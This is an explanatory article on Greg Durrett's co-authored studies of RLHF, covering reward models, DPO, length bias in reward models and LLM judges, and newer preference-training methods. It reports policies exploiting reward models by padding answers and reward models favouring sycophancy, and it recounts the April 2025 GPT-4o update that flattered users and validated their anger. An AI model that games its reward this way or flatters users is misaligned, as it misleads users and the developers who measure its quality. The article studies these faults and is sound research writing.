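# Greg Durrett on reward models, preference data and the evaluation of RLHF

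## Who Greg Durrett is and how preference training works

Greg Durrett is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. He is an associate professor at New York University, in the computer science department and the Center for Data Science, and leads the TAUR (Text Analysis, Understanding, and Reasoning) Lab there. He was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin from 2017 to 2025. He studied computer science and mathematics at MIT and earned his PhD at UC Berkeley, where Dan Klein advised him. According to his NYU Center for Data Science page, the lab's current interests are reasoning about knowledge in text, verifying that what models generate is correct, and making progress on problems that larger models alone do not solve.

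Preference training is a smaller part of that work, though it is close to the part about verification. Chatbot developers need a way to tell good answers from bad ones when no answer key exists, and since about 2022 a common way has been to collect people's judgments and train on them. Between 2023 and 2025 Durrett co-wrote six studies that bear on how well this works. Students led most of them. The study of response length, for example, had three co-authors besides Durrett, all listed by his group, the TAUR Lab: Prasann Singhal, then an undergraduate, and Tanya Goyal and Jiacheng Xu, who took their doctorates there. The findings are therefore joint work, which makes it harder to say what Durrett personally thinks.

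### From comparisons to a score

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text from the web. Little of that text is a helpful reply to a question, so developers next fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good responses. In *Lecture 6* of an NYU course given in early 2026, Durrett describes this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as ordinary language-model training that computes the error only on the response. Given "When was Lincoln born?", the model learns to produce the date. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the resulting SFT model.

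RLHF needs a signal for which responses are better. To get it, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which produces a preference pair. In *Lecture 20* of a 2024 course in Austin, Durrett shows why this is easier than grading each response. Suppose a model is asked who was US president during World War II and answers "Franklin D. Roosevelt, Harry Truman". It is hard to say whether that answer should earn +3, or on what scale, but much easier to say that it is better than one that also lists Herbert Hoover.

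A reward model turns many such pairs into a score. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward r. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the formula reads:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices more probable, using the negative logarithm of the predicted probability as the loss. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap between the rewards a little, whereas if the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows it by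 a larger amount. The prediction depends only on this gap, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, and a reward of 12 means nothing by itself. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and no gap gives 50%.

The formula rests on assumptions about people that are easy to overlook. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course based on a textbook about RLHF, Nathan Lambert objects that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, and on complex matters can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce circular preferences. The reward also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number. Annotators often indicate more than which response they prefer. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, they marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring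 the other, but the researchers reduced this to a binary label for the reward model, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*.

### Training against the score

The language model in training, called the policy, now writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The classic choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. PPO also trains a value function to estimate how much reward to expect, and it weights each response by whether its reward beat that estimate.

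With nothing to hold it back, this procedure drives the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly, including text unlike anything the annotators ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure of distance between probability distributions). Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and q(y) for the probability that the SFT model gives to it. The quantity that training maximizes, on average over the policy's responses, is then:

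r(y) − β · log(p(y) / q(y))

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and β sets its weight in the reward. If β is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to write a response, that response loses 0.1 × log 10, about 0.23, from its reward. The shift is worthwhile only if the response gains at least that much on the reward model's scale. Durrett's reason for the penalty, as he tells students, is that reward models "are not stable enough to make things work". Even with the penalty, developers cannot run PPO indefinitely because of overoptimization, the point past which the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Durrett lists this as a shortcoming of RLHF in *Lecture 7* of the same NYU course.

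Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has a known form:

p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(p(y) / q(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z, because both responses answer the same prompt. The predicted preference then depends only on the probabilities under the policy and the SFT model, so developers can train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, much as in supervised learning. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it is larger when the implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order.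 If β is again 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the predicted preference is only 53%, which leaves plenty of room for further training.

DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO keeps sampling new responses. Durrett also calls DPO's objective "mis-specified", meaning that it optimizes something that is not quite what its users want. A cruder method is best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model generates n responses and the reward model picks one. This needs no further training but takes n times as much compute to run. Developers can also fine-tune on just the preferred responses, but then the model learns nothing from the rejected ones.

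In practice, developers often repeat these steps. According to Durrett, Meta's Llama 2 went through five rounds of training the model, gathering more preferences and fitting a new reward model. The first three rounds used only fine-tuning on best-of-n responses, and PPO came in after that. Developers repeat the steps because different models write differently. Lambert considers it an important assumption of the field that the best preference data comes from the model in training or a close relative. Labels on an older model's responses may carry little information about the current model's mistakes, a problem researchers call distribution shift.

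### Spurious features and LLM judges

A reward model can predict the labels well by relying on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the preferred responses but isn't what makes them better. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 70% of pairs because longer responses tended to contain more information. A model that only counted words would agree with the annotators 70% of the time. This becomes a problem when the policy is trained to maximize the model's score, because padding an answer is easier than improving it. Lambert lists similar biases, including formatting habits, flattery of the user, and undue weight on a response's opening words, and judges verbosity and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery.

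Durrett's co-authored work examines length more closely than any other spurious feature. He teaches the result to his students, but notes in his slides from both 2024 and 2026 that the effect is smaller with modern preference datasets, which are much bigger than the older ones.

The reward cannot reveal such a fault, because the reward is what training has increased. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs does not help much either, since a model that only counted words would also score well; Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". An outside test is therefore needed. Durrett told the Austin class that language models had already saturated many classic tasks and metrics by the time ChatGPT appeared. He described tests such as MMLU, a set of 57 school, college and professional exams, as "very artificial" when the goal is to judge a long written answer.

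Asking people to compare long answers is slow and expensive, so researchers turned to LLM judges. They collect responses from two models, show both to a third model such as GPT-4, and ask which is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If model A beats model B on 120 of 200 prompts, A's win rate is 60%; 50% would mean that the judge chose each model equally often. The opponent is often a fixed older model, so that several new models can be compared on the same scale.

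A win rate is only as reliable as the judge. If the judge and the reward model both favour long answers, a policy that has learned to pad its answers will appear to have improved. Human voters can be biased too. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes, introduced a correction for style because its operators believed that style had a big effect on the results. Durrett ended the class on evaluation without a solution, saying that it "requires human intervention or trust that LLMs are doing reasonable things". Several of the six studies aim to make one of these two options more reliable.

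### Where preference training stands, and what Durrett has said about it

Preference training is no longer as central as it was when ChatGPT came out. Much of the effort has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a maths answer is correct or code passes its tests. Durrett attributes the change to what developers are building, which shifted from chat in 2022 and 2023 to maths, coding and agentic tasks from 2024 to 2026. According to Lambert, developers still use preferences where no right answer exists. Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025 whose training recipe Durrett teaches, still has a DPO stage.

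In these lectures, Durrett gives preference data a modest role, as "a natural way to nudge the model's style" towards more concise or more polite answers. He doubts that anyone could run RLHF for as long as pre-training and get a very good model, mainly because of overoptimization. The older problems remain, though, because a unit test can check whether code runs but not whether an essay is any good. When comparing RLHF with RLVR, he also mentions a small amount of recent work that uses LLM judges in RLVR.

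Outside the papers, Durrett's views on RLHF are recorded mainly in these course slides, which are terse and borrow some material from colleagues. Essays or interviews in which he sets out a position on reward models are hard to find. He did co-write a policy-minded document about AI safety, *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes a day of discussions at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. According to the agenda on the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* page, Durrett led the working group on attacks and defenses. The corresponding part of the report covers prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into a model's input), poisoned training data and the theft of models or private data, but not reward models or preference labels. The report's most closely related remark, that safety "is not always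 a scalar", is in the part on design, and René Vidal led the design group.

We therefore have to infer his position mostly from the joint papers, using the lectures as a check. Three concerns recur in them. First, reward models may learn to favor features that often accompany good answers but don't make them good, especially length. Second, preference labels don't record how strongly an annotator felt, why, or whether the judgment still applies to what the policy now writes. Third, a single score doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong or what standard it failed to meet.

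## What the length study found about reward models and win rates

By 2023 several research groups had noticed that RLHF makes a model's answers longer, and most had attributed this to a quirk of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024), a study from Durrett's lab, examined how much of RLHF's apparent success came from the extra length. Its models are small and old by today's standards, so its numbers describe the open-source RLHF of that time.

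The team ran the whole RLHF procedure on three datasets, starting from Llama models with 7 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack takes technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred; the team used 100,000 pairs. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no human labels. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful output.

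The team compared policies on 500 held-out prompts per dataset using AlpacaFarm, which prompts OpenAI models to simulate a pool of 12 annotators. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about two percentage points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

### How much of the reward came from length

PPO increased both reward and response length on all three datasets. To separate the two effects, the team sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the rewards of the SFT model and the trained policy within each bin. The average of these gains, weighted by the number of responses in each bin, is the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share of the improvement that longer responses do not explain.

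Suppose there are only two length bins. Short responses score 0 before training and 0.1 after, and long responses score 1.0 before and 1.1 after. If the SFT model writes 90% short responses and the trained policy writes 90% long ones, the average reward rises from 0.1 to 1.0. Within each bin it rises by only 0.1, so the non-length share of the gain is 0.1 / 0.9, or 11%.

The share of the reward gain that did not come from longer responses was 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. Almost all of the gain on WebGPT came from moving to longer responses, which already scored higher before PPO began.

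These figures have two limitations. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, so few bins contained many responses from both models. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong and got 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. On WebGPT, the stronger penalty kept responses much closer to their original length. The Stack figure also probably looks better than it should, because the SFT model's responses were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

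### Training on length alone

The next experiment threw out the learned reward model. In its place, PPO received a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, which the team set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward depends only on the response's length. With L at 156, a response of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, one of 118 tokens gets 0.76, and one of 230 tokens gets 0.53. The team also tried a baseline with no further training, which sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest.

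| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, average tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| PPO with learned reward: win rate over SFT (tokens) | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward without KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

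Training with the length-only reward gave win rates within two points of those from the learned reward on every dataset. On WebGPT, a bias towards long answers in the simulated annotators cannot fully explain this result. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while a baseline that picked the longest of eight SFT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. RLCD shows the same pattern. On Stack, the longest-of-eight baseline did nearly as well as both kinds of training, so a length bias in the annotators could account for most of the gain there.

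So training on length alone seems to have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is responsible. The easiest way to lengthen a response is to repeat oneself or ramble, but the SFT model would rarely write such text, so the penalty is larger for it than for relevant description. The win rates fit this explanation on WebGPT and RLCD, where dropping the penalty produced longer responses that won less often. The team did not measure what the extra words contained, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

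A win rate over the SFT model doesn't show what a policy has learned. Training with a reward model built from tens of thousands of preferences and training with a reward that counts tokens produced similar win rates. This doesn't mean the learned reward models taught nothing except length, because two policies can reach the same win rate in different ways.

### Tracing the cause to the reward models

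To find out whether PPO or the reward it was maximizing was responsible for the longer responses, the team first tried to restrain PPO. They strengthened the KL penalty, subtracted a penalty for length, discarded long responses during training, and rescaled the rewards by their running average and spread. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting policy still won 49% of comparisons against standard PPO. But on RLCD, the same change lowered the win rate to 41%. The length penalty made training fail on two of the three datasets, and every policy that trained successfully still wrote longer responses than the SFT model.

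The reward models mattered more. For each one, the team measured accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt. They then retrained the reward models on altered data. "Balancing" removes pairs until the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. "Random pairing" adds pairs in which a response to the prompt is labeled better than a response to a different prompt.

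| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard reward model: accuracy (length correlation) | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| After balancing | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| After random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

The preference data only slightly favored longer responses, yet the scores of reward models trained on it correlated strongly with length. On WebGPT, the standard reward model was less than six points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer response. Balancing removed the correlation there, but accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that the model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation. Random pairing reduced it on all three datasets without hurting accuracy, even though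 the method does not target length.

The best result came from Stack. A policy trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens per response, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and won 57% of comparisons against standard PPO. RLHF can therefore improve responses while shortening them, at least when the data contains something besides length to learn. On RLCD, the policy trained the same way won only 44%.

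To see how the bias arises, the team tracked the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the models never learned to tell those responses apart. When a model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, whether it was right or wrong. The team infers that a small set of easy examples teaches the model to rely on length. Training only on the low-confidence half of the data gave mixed results. On Stack it lowered the correlation with length to 0.31 but made the model much less accurate, and on WebGPT the correlation only fell from 0.72 to 0.67.

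### Is length really a fault?

An answer may be longer because it contains more information. One multiple-choice question in the study's sample outputs asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model picks paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly picks iron nails and aluminium nails, and discusses the other options at length. Another question asks why closing one eye feels different from closing both, and the extra length in that answer is mostly loose discussion of binocular vision. The non-length reward gain counts any improvement that comes with extra length as a length effect, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

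Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate useful length from padding. They divide a response's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. With GPT-4 as the judge, repeating the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, and so did filling it with unrelated detail. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate, and asking for a concise one lowered it. The judge evidently didn't favor length alone, which supports a milder reading of the length study, in which some of the added length was useful. But it doesn't explain why the reward models learned so little besides length.

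The small size of the models is a more serious limitation. The team found that reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate, but those are small too. The problem was not limited to PPO, since DPO also lengthened responses on all three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. The preference for length did depend on what annotators had been judging. A reward model trained on harmlessness preferences had a correlation with length of about −0.3, presumably because the harmless response is often a short refusal.

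Simulated annotators, not people, judged the trained policies. Durrett and his coauthors acknowledge that these annotators may favour length, so they put more weight on other measurements. The bin analysis and the reward models' length correlations do not involve the simulated annotators, so they would hold even if the win rates were worthless.

### Correcting win rates for length

The best-known attempt to remove length from a win rate is Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions and asks GPT-4 Turbo whether it prefers those answers to a fixed baseline's. The corrected version estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

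P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term measures the general difference between the two models, and the instruction term measures how hard each instruction is. The length term depends on the difference in length, with each further increase having a smaller effect. After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. Suppose the model term is −0.5, the length term is +0.5 and the instruction term is 0. The uncorrected win rate is 50%, and the corrected one is logistic(−0.5), about 38%.

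On the original measure, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% against its own standard answers when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to be detailed. After the correction, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models in common, the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Several open models that had gone through RLHF dropped down the leaderboard, as one would expect if their developers had exploited the judge's length bias, knowingly or not.

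Anyone can game the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, which can make the regression attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues only partly fixed this. The correction also assumes that users want to compare answers of equal length, so it discards whatever a longer answer usefully adds. Hu and colleagues proposed instead comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length.

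Chatbot Arena corrects for style in human votes in much the same way. It added answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley-Terry regression behind its rankings. LMArena's later post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

### Newer judges

Whether LLM judges still favour longer answers depends on how the bias is measured. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used pairs written so that one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so a fair judge should call a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter.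 Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer.

All of these models were also among the 21 judges that showed almost no length bias. The discrepancy probably arises because ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so a preference for padding may not show up as a correlation with length. The padded pairs isolate that preference better, but there were only 50 of them. Soumik found a larger bias towards formatting. On 30 pairs with the same content, two human annotators chose the version with markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

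### Newer reward models

Some reward models now have the opposite length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, pairing a wrong answer with a right one that was either concise or wordy. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized wordiness and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one.

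Reward models seem to learn to favor other spurious features much as they did length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, changing as little else as possible, and asked people to judge the same pairs as the reward models. The models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. The models had learned a strong preference from slightly skewed labels, as earlier ones had with length in 2023.

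Sycophancy is harder to remove than length bias. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal representation, but when they did the same for sycophancy, the model also agreed less with users who were right. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Written principles don't necessarily prevent sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of a language model guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Although the constitution discourages sycophancy, the fitted model gave it a positive weight.

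A similar failure occurred in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the problem. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but offline evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released the update on the strength of those results and began withdrawing it three days later.

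A length penalty can shorten a model's answers but make them worse in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a modern reward model with an added length penalty. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model also stated its answers with more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had no such effect. One plausible explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower.

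Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem to another feature. To tell the two apart, developers have to train or select with the corrected reward and then check several features of the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none had done this fully. The length study, one of the 30, reports length, reward and win rate for its corrected policies, but not whether their answers were more confident or less accurate.

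## How preference labels go out of date and lose information

The reward models in the length study learned the wrong thing from their labels. But even a reward model that learns the right thing can become unreliable through distribution shift, as the policy's responses move away from those the annotators compared. Labels, even new ones, also leave out the annotator's reasons and how big the difference between the responses seemed. Durrett co-wrote a study of each problem.

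### Keeping the reward model up to date

To deal with outdated labels, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) proposed discriminator-guided DPO (*D2PO*), which updates the reward model while the policy trains. The method assumes that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. If so, a few new labels can teach the reward model to assess the policy's latest responses sooner than they can teach the policy to write better ones.

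The reward model and the policy both start from the same 1,600 labelled pairs. Training then repeats a loop:

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The reward model picks the better one, and a DPO update trains the policy on that choice.
3. After a batch of these updates, the method takes the pairs whose two rewards were closest and sends them to a trusted judge, such as a person or GPT-4. Choosing pairs at random worked about as well.
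4. The trusted labels update the reward model, and the policy also trains on them.

The reward model never trains on labels it produced. On one task, the loop used two trusted labels for every 32 pairs the reward model labelled.

The team needed tasks with a known reward to check the reward model against. In Word Collector, the policy must use as many of 30 common words as it can in about 50 words, and a program counts them. A second task counts different nouns, and a third compares step-by-step arithmetic with the correct solution. A fourth rewards text that is more probable under a larger language model than under a smaller one.

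The team first trained policies against a fixed reward model, fitted once to 50,000 labels. They regularly sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and checked how often the reward model gave the truly better response the higher score. On most tasks its accuracy fell as training went on, and at some points it was about 50%, which is chance. The updated reward models in D2PO had only a few thousand trusted labels, yet they stayed better than chance and sometimes improved.

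On Word Collector, D2PO needed 100 trusted labels to reach a reward that took 300 when the policy trained on trusted labels alone. These counts exclude the initial 1,600 labels, so the difference in total labels is much smaller than threefold. Part of the benefit also comes from training on new responses, regardless of what labels them. Ordinary DPO with 50,000 old labels reached an average of 12 different nouns per response, while the same loss reached 33 when applied to new responses labelled by a fixed reward model.

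The arithmetic task showed no clear gain. The team also tried using the policy as its own judge, which would remove the need for a separate reward model. Training this way did not converge for the noun and arithmetic tasks, but it gave the best results on the fourth task.

These tasks are very different from chat, and the models had only 125 million parameters, or 1.3 billion for arithmetic. Text that scores well can also be useless. When asked for a memo on the legal requirements for dismissing an employee, one policy produced a string of vague assurances that contained eight of the target words.

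The more realistic test used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 500 labels from GPT-4, which cost $60 per run. D2PO raised GPT-4's ratings more than the alternatives did on the same budget. The team also tried labels from Eurus, a strong reward model of the time, and then tested the trained models on length-controlled AlpacaEval, where the results were mixed. With GPT-4's labels, D2PO scored 8.3%, compared with 6.4% for training on trusted labels alone. With Eurus's labels, D2PO scored 6.3% and training on the labels alone scored 10.4%. Two of the trained models scored about a point below the starting model's 7.3%, although the paper reports that performance did not degrade. A one-point drop could be chance on a test of this size, but the four-point gap with Eurus's labels probably isn't. The evidence that fixed reward models become unreliable is therefore stronger than the evidence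 that D2PO produces a better chatbot.

### Using written reasons to adjust ratings

Even a new label can mean different things to different people. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), using answers to questions about news articles. Eight crowdworkers rated the answers, which came mostly from language models, with five workers rating each one. They marked each answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explained why, producing 12,600 judgments.

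Agreement among the workers was only fair. In one case, several of them pointed to the same omission, that Sherpas might not return, but they disagreed about whether the missing information was minor or major.

The proposed remedy is explanation-based rescaling, in which GPT-4 takes the article, the worker's label and explanation, and any sentences the worker marked as missing, and converts them into a score from 0 to 100. GPT-4 is instructed to work from the worker's feedback and not to judge the answer afresh. Following a rubric, it deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details, at least 40 for a missing major part, and 70 or 100 when the answer contains nothing correct. Researchers can write or change the rubric after labelling without asking the workers again.

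Three experts rescored 145 of the judgments under the same rubric, and the team used their average score as the reference. The simplest alternative gave the four labels fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 points. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score, in points.

| | Missing minor | Missing major | All four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mapping | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
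| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Average GPT-4 score for each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

With the rubric, GPT-4's error was 8.1 points, about the same as the average difference between experts (7 to 10 points). Without the rubric, GPT-4 did worse than the fixed mapping. The fixed mapping also did better on answers missing major information, where the experts disagreed by 13 to 22 points.

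The last row of the table suggests that the explanations contributed less than the overall result implies. There, every answer with the same label gets the same score, the average GPT-4 had assigned to that label, whatever the worker wrote. The error is 8.4 points, almost as low as with the individual explanations. Most of the improvement therefore came from putting the labels in better places on the scale. The original mapping gave answers missing minor details 70 points, the bottom of the range the rubric allows. The explanations did help to rank answers within that category, which no fixed mapping can do. GPT-4's scores there had a correlation of 0.45 with the experts'.

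Rescaling hardly changed the average correlation between two workers' ratings, which was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues regard this as a success, because they wanted finer scores without erasing real differences of opinion. But if workers had disagreed mainly because they used the scale differently, a method that corrects for this should have raised the correlation. Either most of the disagreement was real, or GPT-4 did not correct for the differences in how workers used the scale.

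The study did not train a model on the new scores. It suggests that RLHF could use them, but its data are ratings of single answers, not preference pairs.

### Asking which preference is stronger

Comparing two responses avoids the rating scale but discards the size of the difference. Preferring a correct medical answer to a dangerous one produces the same label as slightly preferring the wording of one correct answer to that of another. Some developers also ask annotators how strong each preference is, which brings back the scale. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, cite the rescaling study as evidence that such ratings are inconsistent, and propose asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger.

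The annotator sees two preferences, A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. The prompts can differ. If the first is stronger, then in terms of the reward r:

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

Training uses the weaker gap as a margin for the stronger pair. The loss for the stronger pair is

−log σ([r(A) − r(B)] − [r(C) − r(D)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose A and B are the two medical answers and the model's current rewards put them 1.5 apart, while C and D are 1.0 apart. Ordinary training would look only at the gap of 1.5, giving a loss of 0.20. With the margin, only 0.5 counts, the loss is 0.47, and the update pushes A and B apart about twice as hard. If the gap between A and B were only 0.5, the loss would rise to 0.97.

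The weaker gap stays fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by shrinking that gap, or even by learning to prefer D to C. When the team applied the method to DPO, they limited the margin to between 0 and 10 and computed it from a slowly changing copy of the policy, because training was unstable without these measures.

The main experiments used about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored every response. The team used the difference between the two scores in each pair as a proxy for preference strength, to decide which of two preferences was stronger. They did not give the new method the scores themselves.

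They tried two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. Random sampling draws two preferences and trains the stronger one. A preference stronger than 90% of the others wins about nine in ten of its comparisons, compared with about one in ten for a preference stronger than 10%, so strong preferences get far more training. Iterative sampling matches every preference with two weaker ones, so all preferences get the same amount of training. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Label accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs that the model ranks correctly.

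| | Label accuracy | Win rate over plain DPO | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| DPO with the true score differences as margins | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling was much better for predicting labels, but random sampling produced the model that wrote better responses. The same was true with an 8-billion-parameter model, where iterative sampling had higher accuracy (82% vs. 71%) but a lower win rate (56% vs. 63%).

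This is possible because accuracy counts every pair equally. Suppose that 70 of 100 pairs are weak preferences, where the wrong choice loses 1 point of quality, and 30 are strong ones, where it loses 5. One model ranks 60 weak pairs and 20 strong pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 80%. Another ranks 45 weak pairs and 26 strong pairs correctly, for 71%. The first model's mistakes reduce quality by 60 points in total, and the second's by 45. Chittepu and colleagues found this kind of difference in their models, where iterative sampling did better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones. They suspect that it overfitted to weak preferences, which are noisier.

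They support this with a theorem that bounds a model's error on new pairs. The bound contains the term √(Σ 1/m²), where m is the margin of each training pair. A margin of 1 adds 1 to the sum and a margin of 0.1 adds 100, so the bound is looser for data with many weak preferences. But the theorem assumes a linear reward function, and a looser bound does not mean the error is larger.

Something else must also be involved, since plain DPO also gives every preference equal weight and reached only 71% accuracy. In another test, the team flipped up to half of the labels for which preference was stronger; flipping half makes them random. The accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly, so its high accuracy can't depend on knowing which preference is stronger. The win rates of both methods fell as the noise increased, however. With only 7,500 preferences, the trade-off nearly disappeared. When the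 team used four comparisons per preference, both methods won 77% of the time.

The win rates come from UltraRM, a reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data as the policies, so it could share their faults. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 69% of the time on 512 prompts, and for a judge of that quality, a difference of 4.6 points between the two sampling methods is not large. Random sampling also ranked first on AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge. The win rate of random sampling is within the margin of error of the result with true score differences, so comparisons seem to work about as well as ratings here, but not clearly better.

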